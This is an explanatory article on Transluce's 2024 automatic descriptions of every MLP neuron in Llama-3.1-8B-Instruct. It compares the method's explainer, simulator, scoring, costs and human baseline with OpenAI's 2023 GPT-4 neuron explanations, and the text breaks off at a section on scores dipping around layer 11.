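# Transluce's automatic descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B

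## What is a neuron description, and what did OpenAI claim in 2023?

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained AI model. One of its simplest products is the neuron description, a plain-language phrase saying which text activates a single unit of the network. In October 2024 Transluce, a newly founded non-profit research lab, released descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta with eight billion parameters. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains the method, which rebuilds one that OpenAI published in May 2023. A fine-tuned version of OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4o-mini wrote the released descriptions, though Transluce also trained an open model for the same job.

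People mostly want neuron descriptions so that they can trace a model's behaviour to a cause. Choi and colleagues list spurious correlations that make a model less accurate or less fair, knowledge that the model holds but does not show, and the sources of faults that users have already noticed. When OpenAI announced its own method, it said that people may not be able to tell from a model's outputs whether it relies on biased heuristics or engages in deception. The network itself can be inspected, but Transluce's founders describe its contents as "megabytes of arbitrary floating-point numbers". Once each neuron has a label in words, a user can search the labels, group them and switch off the neurons behind a group. A single anecdote, from a reader of the founders' launch letter, illustrates the sort of use Transluce had in mind. The reader reported asking Llama how many times the letter r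 occurs in "berry", and the model answered zero. Transluce's interface showed active neurons with labels about currency and Indian cities, which the reader guessed was because "Rs" can stand for rupees. With those neurons suppressed, the model correctly answered two.

Writing the labels by hand is not practical at this scale. The human expert who described 100 Llama neurons for Transluce took about 3.6 minutes per neuron. Transluce describes every neuron twice, so at that pace the whole model would take about 55,000 hours.

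### Neurons, activations and descriptions

Llama-3.1-8B processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's internal state separately. In each layer, the MLP computes a list of 14,336 intermediate numbers for every token. Each position in that list is an MLP neuron, and the number in that position is the neuron's activation for that token.

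In Llama the activation is a product of two terms:

activation = SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z)

Here z is the token's internal state as it enters the block, and w₁ and w₂ are lists of the neuron's learned weights. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive inputs nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The second term can have either sign, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Transluce calls this sign the neuron's polarity and describes the two polarities separately.

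One of the neurons that Choi and colleagues show relates to reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error with rewards. To see what a neuron responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the model and keep the excerpts on which the neuron's activation peaks, called exemplars. This neuron's exemplars include a request for a Python function that computes an "upper confidence bound in rl", a list of settings for the Q-learning algorithm, and a passage about learning to steer a vehicle. The automated description reads "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", followed by a few sample terms such as "off-policy". A human expert working from the same kind of evidence also wrote that the neuron marks terms related to reinforcement learning, but gave a longer and different list of samples. Although most readers would take the two descriptions to mean the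 same thing, the automated one scored 0.83 and the human one 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

This kind of description summarizes evidence about what activates the neuron. It does not cover how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a study of how the model handles ethical prompts, uses Transluce's descriptions only to classify the activity it measured. It does not treat a label about morality as proof that the neuron performs moral reasoning.

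Researchers disagree about whether neurons are the right units to describe. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate on several unrelated things, and much of the field has turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that neurons should be reconsidered. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that could reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs while every other unit stayed at its average value. About 200 MLP neurons reproduced it almost perfectly, a set as small as those they found with autoencoder features. The task is narrow and all four authors are affiliated with Transluce, but the result is a current reason to want good labels for neurons.

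### OpenAI's three steps

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, do all the labelling. The subject model, the one whose neurons they described, was the much smaller GPT-2 XL. It has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers of 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 neurons in total. They called the resulting texts "explanations", which Transluce calls "descriptions".

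*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that before using GPT-4, the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, picked the five excerpts containing its highest activations. The team then set negative activations to zero, rescaled the rest to a range of 0 to 10, and rounded them to whole numbers, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026).

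1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives the excerpts as a list, one token per line with its activation beside it, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron activates on. In this role GPT-4 is the explainer.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some other excerpts, without the activations, and predicts a value from 0 to 10 for every token. In this role it is the simulator. The prediction is an average over the possible answers, weighted by the probability that GPT-4 gives each one, so if it puts half its probability on 8 and half on 10, the prediction is 9.
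3. **Score.** A program compares the predicted activations with the real ones and computes their correlation.

If someone who has never seen the neuron's activations can predict them from the explanation, the explanation must contain information about the neuron.

Most neurons are quiet on most text, so a test using only random excerpts would contain few activations to predict. But if the test used only the excerpts with the strongest activations, it would seldom check a vague explanation against text on which the neuron is silent. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes on the paper, describes the compromise OpenAI called "top-and-random" scoring, which combines excerpts from the top of the neuron's range with excerpts chosen at random. A vague explanation such as "technical words" will lead the simulator to predict activity throughout the random excerpts,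 which lowers the score.

### What the simulation score measures

The simulation score is a Pearson correlation, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight-line relation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes out the version in OpenAI's released code. With a for the real activation at a token, p for the predicted one, and ā and p̄ for their averages over all tokens of all test excerpts, the score is

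r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and 0 means no linear relation. A negative score means the predictions tend to be high where the activations are low.

In an invented example, a neuron like the one for reinforcement learning has real activations of 0, 0, 8 and 10 on a text of four tokens, with an average of 4.5. The simulator predicts 0, 1, 6 and 9, with an average of 4.

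| Token | Real | Real minus 4.5 | Predicted | Predicted minus 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −4.5 | 0 | −4 | 18 |
| new | 0 | −4.5 | 1 | −3 | 13.5 |
| learning | 8 | 3.5 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| policy | 10 | 5.5 | 9 | 5 | 27.5 |

The products add up to 66. The squared deviations add up to 83 for the real activations and 54 for the predictions, and the square root of 83 × 54 is about 66.9. The score is 66 / 66.9, or about 0.99, even though three of the four predictions were wrong. If the simulator had swapped its values for "new" and "policy", predicting 0, 9, 6 and 1, the score would have dropped to about −0.21.

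If we halve every prediction, to 0, 0.5, 3 and 4.5, each prediction's deviation halves too, so the products add up to 33 instead of 66. The squared deviations of the predictions add up to 13.5 instead of 54, and the square root of 83 × 13.5 is about 33.5. The top and bottom of the fraction have both halved, so the score is still 0.99. Chen proves that multiplying all predictions by any positive number, or adding any constant to them, does not change the score. A high score therefore shows that the simulator got the pattern of activations right, but not that it correctly predicted how strong they were.

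Because the score is calculated over all the tokens together, a simulator can get part of its score by predicting higher values throughout the excerpts where the neuron is active than in the random ones, and part by picking out the right tokens within an excerpt. The score does not show how much comes from each. It also depends on both the explanation and the simulator, so a low score may come from a poor explanation, a simulator that misreads a good one, or a neuron that has no short explanation.

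OpenAI also used a more direct test called ablation scoring. Researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the subject model is running, and measure how much its next-token predictions change. They compare that change with the one caused by fixing the neuron at its average value. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the model's output intact and 0 if they do no better than the average. Atkinson and Feucht call this the gold standard, but it takes a lot of compute, and the OpenAI team mostly used correlation after finding that it tracked ablation scores reasonably well. The team also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, in case GPT-4's explanations conveyed information in wording that only another copy of GPT-4 could use.

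### What OpenAI reported

GPT-4 produced an explanation and a score for all 307,200 neurons, and most of the scores were low. Choi and colleagues cite an average of 0.151. Chen recomputed the scores of 400 neurons from GPT-4's stored predictions, matched the published figure for every one, and got an average of 0.160. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line fit to the predictions can account for, which at 0.151 is about 2 per cent. Jeff Wu, one of the paper's authors, told TechCrunch that most of the explanations "score quite poorly", in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors*. Wu said that many neurons activate on five or six different things with no discernible pattern, and that sometimes there is a pattern that GPT-4 fails to find.

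Over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took a score that high to mean that the explanation, as measured by GPT-4, accounts for most of what the neuron does on the text that activates it most. It added that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Lee and colleagues report that they are mostly in the early layers, and *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses OpenAI's data, also notes that scores fall with depth.

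Several comparisons came with the release:

- Humans wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, though human explanations scored low too.
- More capable explainers did better. Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow.
- Larger subject models were harder to explain. OpenAI suggested that their later layers might be to blame.
- Scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its explanation and then revised it in light of the neuron's activations on them.
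- Scores also rose when the team trained subject models with a different activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output.

The third of these is awkward for the whole programme, since people most want to understand the large models. OpenAI based its hope on the second, because if better explainers write better explanations, the method should improve as AI does.

A further experiment suggests that the low scores were partly due to the neurons rather than GPT-4. Any weighted mixture of a layer's neurons also yields one number per token, so the same three steps apply to it. The team started with random mixtures in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain and simulate each one, adjusted the weights to bring the mixture closer to the simulation, and repeated the process. The resulting mixtures scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. High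 scores were expected because the procedure looks for mixtures that are easy to explain, and the model may not use those mixtures. Still, the result shows that the same explainer and simulator could score well on mixtures that were easier to explain.

The procedure took a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues found that the explanation prompt averaged 2,338 tokens, partly because listing every token with its activation takes about four times as many tokens as the plain text. That comes to roughly 700 million input tokens for 307,200 neurons, before any simulation. Outsiders also could not repeat the procedure exactly. The simulation step needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible answer, and OpenAI's interface did not provide these for GPT-4, so Lee and colleagues had to use a version of GPT-3.5 as their simulator.

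### OpenAI's own caveats

OpenAI called its published explanations "imperfect" and warned that a neuron's behaviour may be too complex for the short explanations it had asked for. The neuron may be polysemantic, or it may represent a single concept that people have no word for.

The explanations also describe only a correlation between text and high activation, not the mechanism that produces the activation. An explanation that scores well on ordinary web text could therefore fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text if the correlation no longer holds there.

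Finally, the explanations describe what activates a neuron but not what effect the neuron has. OpenAI's example is a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal to later layers that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. "Activates on full stops" would be correct and get the same high score in both cases, though switching the neuron off would affect the model's writing very differently. Within months, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's explanations against both the neurons' activations and their effects, and found high error rates and little or no causal effect even among the most confident explanations.

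## How did Transluce describe every neuron?

Transluce kept OpenAI's three steps but rebuilt each one. It gave the explainer a more compact prompt, had it write 25 candidate descriptions for each polarity of each neuron, and trained a small simulator to pick the best one.

One example is L31/N8883, which is neuron 8,883 in layer 31, the last layer because the count starts at 0. Choi and colleagues print four excerpts on which its activation is strongly positive: legal text in capitals about what shareholders "WILL BE ABLE TO OBTAIN", a Russian sentence about data sets, a bug tracker entry with the status "NOTABUG", and an Italian sentence about black holes. The excerpts have no common topic or language, but all four contain the letters "ab" or their Cyrillic equivalent, in "ABLE", the Russian "наборов", "NOTABUG" and the Italian "stabilito".

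### Collecting the exemplars

To find such excerpts, Transluce ran Llama over LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots, and a ten-billion-token sample of FineWeb, a very large collection of web pages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a chat model that first learned from web text, so the team wanted both kinds of text to catch a wide range of neuron behaviour.

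Every sequence is at most 95 tokens long. Transluce took the first 95 tokens of each conversation, including the 30 that open every Llama chat. Those 30 give the model's knowledge cutoff and the date, then mark the start of the user's turn. Transluce took 65 consecutive tokens at random from each web page and put the same 30 in front, so Llama processed the excerpt as if a user had sent it. Because the sequences are so short, a neuron that needs several paragraphs of context before it activates would be hard to spot.

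Transluce divided the sequences into training, validation and test sets of equal size, each split evenly between conversations and web excerpts. The explainer reads exemplars from the training set, the simulator ranks the candidate descriptions on the validation set, and the test set is used for a final check of some top-ranked descriptions. If the ranking used the exemplars the explainer had read, a description could rank first by listing words from them.

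The sample command in *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, Transluce's guide to the code, processes a million sequences and keeps the 100 with the highest peak activations for each neuron. The exemplars therefore come from the extreme end of a neuron's range. Choi and colleagues report that some of the model behaviour they wanted to explain depended on weaker activations, which the descriptions may not cover.

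### Why each neuron gets two descriptions

A Llama neuron's activation is SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z), where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ). A few invented values show how the two factors combine.

| w₁ · z | SiLU(w₁ · z) | w₂ · z | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | −0.14 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −0.14 | −2 | 0.3 |

The first term acts as a gate that either allows a strong activation or keeps the activation near zero. When the gate is open, the second term decides the sign. Text that pushes the neuron to 5.7 may not resemble text that pushes it to −5.7, so a single description of "strong activations" could mix two different kinds of text.

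Sometimes the two polarities are related. One neuron has its most negative activations on text about the Pacific Northwest, such as salmon fishing in Puget Sound and houses for sale in Kent, Washington. Its most positive activations are on text about the "eastern sierra" and beers from the east coast, and on a time stamp ending in "-0500", the time zone of the eastern United States. Choi and colleagues label the neuron "West/East coast".

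Transluce collected separate exemplars for each polarity, so it needed 917,504 descriptions in total. Later papers include the sign in the neuron's name. For example, Arora and colleagues write L23/N8079- for the negative side of a neuron in layer 23, which is described as activating on the word "is" in connection with state capitals.

### The explainer's prompt

Choi and colleagues thought that OpenAI's list of tokens and numbers broke up the text and made it hard for the explainer to read. They left the text intact and put double braces around the strongly activating tokens, much as Lee and colleagues had done in 2023. For one of the L31/N8883 exemplars, with token boundaries and numbers made up for illustration, the two layouts would be:

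- **OpenAI's list:** WILL 0, BE 0, AB 10, LE 1, TO 0, with each pair on its own line
- **Transluce's text:** WILL BE {{AB}}LE TO

With braces, the explainer no longer sees how strong each activation is, but the prompt has room for more text. Each prompt holds 10 to 20 exemplars, compared with five in OpenAI's. The threshold for marking a token also adjusts so that the explainer always has at least three marked tokens. EleutherAI, another non-profit research group, uses a similar layout with double angle brackets. The marked phrases in its sample prompt include "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", which makes the answer, idioms, easy to guess.

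The instructions come before the exemplars. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) print a version of them in *ADAG*, a later Transluce project that uses the same explainer. In that version, Transluce asks the explainer to describe the features of the text that make the neuron activate strongly, and explains that consecutive activating tokens share one pair of braces. It also notes that an activation can depend only on the words up to that point, so the description should not rely on anything later. This is because Llama processes each token without access to the ones after it.

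Transluce also put one solved example in the prompt before the real exemplars. It came from a set of 19 "neuron puzzles" that OpenAI had published with known answers. Transluce dropped this example once it had trained an explainer for the task.

### Choosing among the candidates

A language model that gets the same prompt several times can give quite different answers. Transluce made use of this by sampling several descriptions and keeping the one with the highest simulation score, a procedure called best-of-k, where k is the number of samples. To vary the answers further, it changed the number and choice of exemplars from one sample to the next, along with the solved example. These are five candidates for the positive side of L31/N8883, slightly shortened:

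| Candidate description | Score |
|---|---|
| Specific delimited terms, particularly technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Tokens with specific capitalized letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB", "aty", "НАБ", "EB" | 0.86 |
| Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or the quality of something | 0.08 |

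The first candidate seems to describe the braces in the prompt rather than the neuron. The last probably comes from reading the fragment "stab" as the start of "stable". Only the third is broadly right, although "aty" does not fit the pattern.

The five scores average 0.25, which is the expected score if we pick one candidate at random. If we drew two and kept the better one, the expected score would be 0.45. With three it would be 0.61, with four 0.74, and with all five it is always 0.86. This neuron is an unusually good case for the method because one candidate scores far higher than the others. When all the candidates have similar scores, extra samples add little.

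For each polarity, the ranking uses the 20 validation sequences with the strongest activations and five random ones, in the style of OpenAI's top-and-random scoring. Because 20 of the 25 sequences are top activations, the score mostly reflects how well a description works on the text that activates the neuron most.

### A smaller simulator

Transluce had 25 candidate descriptions for each of 917,504 polarities, or about 23 million in total. Scoring each description on 25 sequences meant simulating about 573 million sequences. OpenAI's simulation method was too slow for this because it relied on prompting alone, which takes a large and capable model, and its prompt had to include separators and placeholders for every token. It also needed answer probabilities, which ruled out most proprietary models.

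Transluce instead fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only to simulate neurons. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. The simulator reads a description followed by a piece of text, with no instructions or solved examples. At each position in the text, it predicts the neuron's activation on OpenAI's scale of 0 to 10, where a normal language model would predict the next token. In Choi and colleagues' example, the description is "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines for submissions or applications" and the text is "Submissions are due September 1st". Llama splits this text into eight tokens, so the simulator produces eight predictions in one pass.

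The simulator should learn from accurate descriptions paired with real activations, but Transluce needed a simulator to find out which descriptions were accurate. Hand-written descriptions would have solved this problem but would have been very expensive, so the team trained the simulator in two stages instead.

1. **Random descriptions.** Transluce took 2,000 random neurons and added 109 whose descriptions mentioned Llama's control tokens, such as the marker that opens a text. This gave 4,218 polarities with 25 sequences each, or about 105,000 training examples. Each example paired a sequence with a randomly chosen candidate description, which could be good or bad.
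2. **Selected descriptions.** The first simulator then ranked the candidates for another 2,000 neurons. Transluce trained a second simulator on the winners, with five sequences for each, and used this one for all the later scoring.

Even when many of the descriptions are poor, the first stage can teach a model something about which words in a description go with which activations. The model can then tell better candidates from worse ones, which gives the second stage cleaner data. But Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator may learn to link descriptions to activations in ways that people cannot interpret, and so give high scores to descriptions that people would find less clear.

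The simulator could not score a description that named a control token, because its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, treated the name as the token itself. Transluce therefore added four stand-in tokens to the vocabulary and replaced every control token in the input with one of them.

Transluce also requires the simulator and the subject model to share a tokenizer. The simulator makes one prediction per token, and the scoring program compares these with the subject model's activations token by token. If the two models split a word differently, the lists don't line up. This limit affected the ADAG project in 2026. Arora and colleagues used Transluce's explainer and simulator for Llama, but they had no matching pair for Qwen3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with its own tokenizer, so they used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

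Researchers can also extend the method to other kinds of units by training a new simulator. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed Transluce's recipe to train a simulator for sparse autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features.

### From GPT-4o-mini to an open explainer

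Best-of-k improves descriptions but is wasteful, because the explainer writes dozens of candidates and Transluce discards nearly all of them. Distillation reduces this waste by training an explainer on descriptions that were the best of 50, which should help it write similar descriptions more often on its first attempt. Transluce did this twice, starting from GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI offers only as a paid service.

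1. The ordinary GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidates for each polarity of 2,000 random neurons, and Transluce kept the best of each 50.
2. Transluce fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these winners through OpenAI's service.
3. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidates for each polarity of all 458,752 neurons. The winners make up the released database.
4. Transluce took the descriptions of 8,000 neurons from the database and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them. This is the open explainer.

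Choi and colleagues released descriptions written by a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, although the announcement offers the weights of a Llama model that it calls "an explainer model finetuned to produce them". The Llama explainer was made last and scored slightly higher, but the team chose the GPT-4o-mini descriptions because they could produce them faster. Running the Llama explainer would have tied up their own graphics processors (GPUs), while the GPT-4o-mini explainer was limited only by how quickly OpenAI's service answered.

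Scores from the same simulator, or its first-stage version, determined which descriptions counted as good at each step. If the simulator gives higher scores to a certain kind of wording, such as lists of word fragments in quotation marks, both explainers will have learned to write that way.

### What is open and what is not

Transluce published its write-up on 23 October 2024 and released the code, *observatory* (2024), eight days later under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The weights for the explainer and simulator are under the same licence on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as Transluce's *llama_8b_explainer* and *llama_8b_simulator*. The explainer's documentation page is empty, so users have to work from the code and the write-up. The exemplars are a separate 427-gigabyte download, so others don't have to run the whole corpus through Llama again.

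Transluce's list of shared models on Hugging Face does not include the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune the model but keeps the weights, so Transluce could not have released them. Outsiders can read the descriptions, score them again with the open simulator, and write new ones with the open explainer, but they cannot rerun the step that produced the database. Transluce also trained the simulator on descriptions from a GPT-4o-mini explainer, and trained the Llama explainer to imitate one.

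The repository's setup instructions list keys for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's paid services as "always required", although the code also includes a configuration for the Llama explainer. Transluce wrote in the code guide that it planned to release the code for fine-tuning a simulator "soon". Without that code, a team working on a model with a different tokenizer would have to rebuild the training from the description in the write-up.

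### What it cost

Choi and colleagues put the cost at about $0.046 per neuron and give the figures behind it. They do not split the generation cost between input and output, but rates of $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens reproduce their total of $15,951.40 to the cent.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text read by the explainer | 50.8 billion tokens | $15,237 |
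| Text written by the explainer | 595 million tokens | $714 |
| Simulation | 2,891 GPU-hours | $5,174 |
| Total | | $21,125 |

Describing all 458,752 neurons cost $21,125, or about $0.046 per neuron. Each neuron has two descriptions, so each description cost about $0.023. Nearly three-quarters of the money paid for the explainer to process exemplars. Its input averaged roughly 2,200 tokens per prompt across 23 million candidates. This is slightly less than OpenAI's prompt used, although Transluce's contained two to four times as many excerpts, most of them longer. Without the braces, the same excerpts would have cost several times more to process.

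Choi and colleagues say they chose each description from 25 candidates, though Arora and colleagues later wrote that it was the best of 20. The simulation time supports 25, because Choi and colleagues report that scoring one description for every neuron would take 116 GPU-hours and that they used 2,891, almost exactly 25 times as much.

The $0.046 covers only the final run over all the neurons. It excludes computing the exemplars, which Transluce says takes around 64 hours on two A100s, the type of GPU it also used for simulation. At about $1.79 per GPU-hour, the price implied by the simulation bill, that adds about $230. If the 64 hours cover only one of the three data sets, the exemplars would still add less than $700, or under a fifth of a cent per neuron. The $0.046 also excludes the best-of-50 sampling for the first distillation, which involved 200,000 candidates, less than one per cent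 of the number in the final run.

Choi and colleagues don't say how much they spent on fine-tuning the two explainers and two simulators, on the prompts they tried and rejected, or on the researchers' time. Someone describing another model with the same tokenizer can reuse most of that work and might pay close to $0.046 per neuron. For a model with a different tokenizer, they would also have to pay to train a new simulator.

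## Are the descriptions better than GPT-4's or a human expert's?

Choi and colleagues at Transluce compared their automatic descriptions with a human expert's on 100 neurons, and the automatic ones scored slightly higher. The team never had GPT-4 describe Llama's neurons, so the results cannot show whether GPT-4 would have done better or worse.

### The gap with OpenAI's scores

The scores cluster near or above 0.5 in most layers of Llama, but mostly near 0 in OpenAI's plots for GPT-2 XL. However, the explainer wasn't the only thing that changed between the two projects.

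| | OpenAI, 2023 | Transluce, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Text | 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data | Chats and web pages, up to 95 tokens |
| Explainer | GPT-4 | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini |
| Simulator | GPT-4, prompted | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned |
| Test sequences | 5 top, 5 random | 20 top, 5 random |

The choice of simulator greatly affects the scores. Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions of 100 neurons with two simulators. The average was 0.61 with the fine-tuned one and 0.38 with Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model that they prompted in OpenAI's way. OpenAI's average was 0.151, so switching to the prompted simulator removes about half of the gap between OpenAI's average and 0.61. Chen scored the same GPT-4 explanations of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons with three simulators. The average was 0.160 with GPT-4, 0.125 with a prompted Llama-3.1-8B,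 and 0.197 with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text.

The choice of text also affects the scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) got average simulation scores between 0.567 and 0.705 for the autoencoder features of a small language model, depending on which of four text collections they used. That range is too small to explain the whole gap, but it is larger than many improvements reported in this field. The researchers warn that differences in scores between papers may reflect the pipeline rather than the thing under study.

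It is harder to say whether the change of subject model raises or lowers the scores. OpenAI found that larger models were harder to explain, so we would expect lower scores for Llama. But it also found that a neuron's activation function affects its score, and Llama uses a different one from GPT-2.

Choi and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison when they tested the format of the prompt. They gave GPT-4o-mini, without fine-tuning, either OpenAI's list of tokens and activations or their own text with marked tokens. Across 2,000 neurons, the marked text led to higher scores with the fine-tuned simulator. That simulator had been trained on descriptions written with marked text, so they repeated the test on 100 neurons with the prompted Llama-3.1-70B, and the marked text again led to higher scores.

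Even with OpenAI's format, the scores were above 0.151. GPT-4o-mini is weaker than GPT-4, so better explaining is unlikely to have produced this difference. Choi and colleagues mention the subject model and the text as possible causes, and choosing the best of several samples may also have helped.

The advantage of marked text may not carry over to GPT-4. Lee and colleagues had tried several formats on random GPT-2 XL neurons, using a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator:

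| Explainer | OpenAI's list | Text with marked tokens | Text followed by a list of active tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.096 | 0.113 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4 | 0.121 | 0.124 | 0.124 |

The new formats helped GPT-3.5 but made no significant difference to GPT-4, which apparently worked well enough with the awkward list. With the best format, GPT-3.5 scored about as well as GPT-4 did with any of them. The GPT-3.5 scores come from 960 neurons and the GPT-4 scores from 480, but they are the nearest thing to a comparison between GPT-4 and a cheaper explainer on the same subject model. They make it plausible that a cheap explainer with a good prompt can match GPT-4. The shorter formats would mainly make GPT-4 cheaper to use.

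### The human expert

To find a strong human baseline, Transluce had four experts describe a few random neurons and chose the one whose descriptions consistently scored highest. This expert, one of the paper's authors, then described one polarity of each of 100 random neurons from all layers. The expert worked from the same pool of exemplars as the explainer and did not see the automated descriptions.

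The expert could also use the simulator to score a description on the validation set, then revise it and try again, and did so about three times per neuron on average. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini explainer produced 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron. For both the expert and the explainer, Transluce took the description with the highest validation score and scored it again on the test set.

| Simulator | Automated | Human | Neurons where the automated description scored higher |
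|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The second simulator is included because the fine-tuned one may favour the automated descriptions. The fine-tuned simulator learned from descriptions written by a GPT-4o-mini explainer, so it may predict better from that model's phrasing than from a person's, even when both descriptions mean the same thing. This might be why the two very similar descriptions of the reinforcement learning neuron scored 0.83 and 0.74.

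The automated descriptions also scored higher than the human ones when the simulator was Llama-3.1-70B, which had no training on these descriptions. Their lead is roughly a tenth of the human score with either simulator, so familiar wording is unlikely to explain all of it. But the evidence is weaker with the 70B model. If the two kinds of description were equally good, a difference as large as the one with the 70B model would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time, compared with about four times in a billion for the fine-tuned simulator. Both simulators also come from the Llama 3.1 family and may respond to wording in similar ways.

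The unequal number of attempts is a bigger problem. The best of 25 descriptions will usually beat the best of three from the same writer, and most of the improvement comes from the first few extra samples. Choi and colleagues do not report how the explainer did on these neurons with only three samples, so its lead might disappear with equal attempts. But the expert could learn from each score before trying again, while the explainer wrote its candidates independently, so each human attempt was probably worth more than one sample.

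For someone who just needs labels, money and time are a better basis for comparison than the number of attempts. Writing and scoring 25 candidate descriptions costs about two cents, while the expert needed 3.6 minutes. The experiment is good evidence that Transluce's whole procedure can describe neurons about as well as a skilled person, but it does not show that one automated description is usually better than one human description.

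In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave worse explanations than humans. Transluce's human baseline was quite different, so its result doesn't necessarily reverse that finding. OpenAI used contractors, while Transluce picked its best-scoring expert and let that person optimize the score. The subject models and simulators also differed.

Choi and colleagues also found that the scores of human and automated descriptions were correlated across neurons with both simulators, so neurons that were hard for the expert to describe tended to be hard for the explainer too. They consider this a good sign, though not enough to show that the simulator scores descriptions as people would.

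### More samples or a better explainer

Choi and colleagues measured how the average score of the winning description grows with k, the number of candidates. It follows a power law that levels off, which we can write as

score = a − b / kᶜ

where a is the limit that the score approaches, b is how far below the limit a single sample falls, and c sets how quickly the difference shrinks. With invented values of 0.7 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.5 for c, one sample would score 0.40, four would score 0.55, 16 about 0.63 and 64 about 0.66. Each fourfold increase in cost halves the remaining distance to 0.7, so the first few extra samples bring most of the benefit.

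The team fitted this kind of curve to the ordinary GPT-4o-mini's results for up to 25 samples, averaged over 2,000 neurons. The curve accurately predicted the averages for 26 to 50 samples. Researchers can therefore estimate in advance whether a larger run would be worth the money.

Distillation gives better results for the same number of samples. With 50 samples, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini reached a score that would take the ordinary version about 150. Its fitted curve also has a higher limit, so beyond a certain point the ordinary model could not catch up however many samples it produced. The Llama explainer scored higher still, but by a much smaller margin. People can therefore use an open model with eight billion parameters instead of a paid service without losing quality, at least by the simulator's scores.

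These comparisons use only the fine-tuned simulator, so they cannot show whether the distilled explainers describe neurons more accurately or just use wording that suits the simulator. The test with Llama-3.1-70B covered the distilled explainer and the human expert but not the ordinary GPT-4o-mini, so it doesn't answer this question either.

With the ordinary GPT-4o-mini, putting more solved examples in the prompt lowered the average score over 1,000 neurons for every value of k, although this is a common way to improve a language model's answers. Choi and colleagues suspect that the extra examples made the candidates more alike, which leaves best-of-k with less to choose from. But they point out that this can't explain why the score also fell when there was only one candidate.

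The other was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through intermediate steps before answering. It lowered the scores in a test on 2,000 neurons, and the team again suspects a loss of variety. They wrote two solved examples for this prompt, and if the prompt included both, the extra example may account for some of the drop. Transluce also devised the reasoning steps itself, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model by current standards. The result is a reason not to add reasoning to this pipeline, but it is weak evidence of how a model trained to reason would do.

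### The dip around layer 11

The average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises. OpenAI had found that scores in GPT-2 XL fell with depth, so the rise in Llama's later layers is new.

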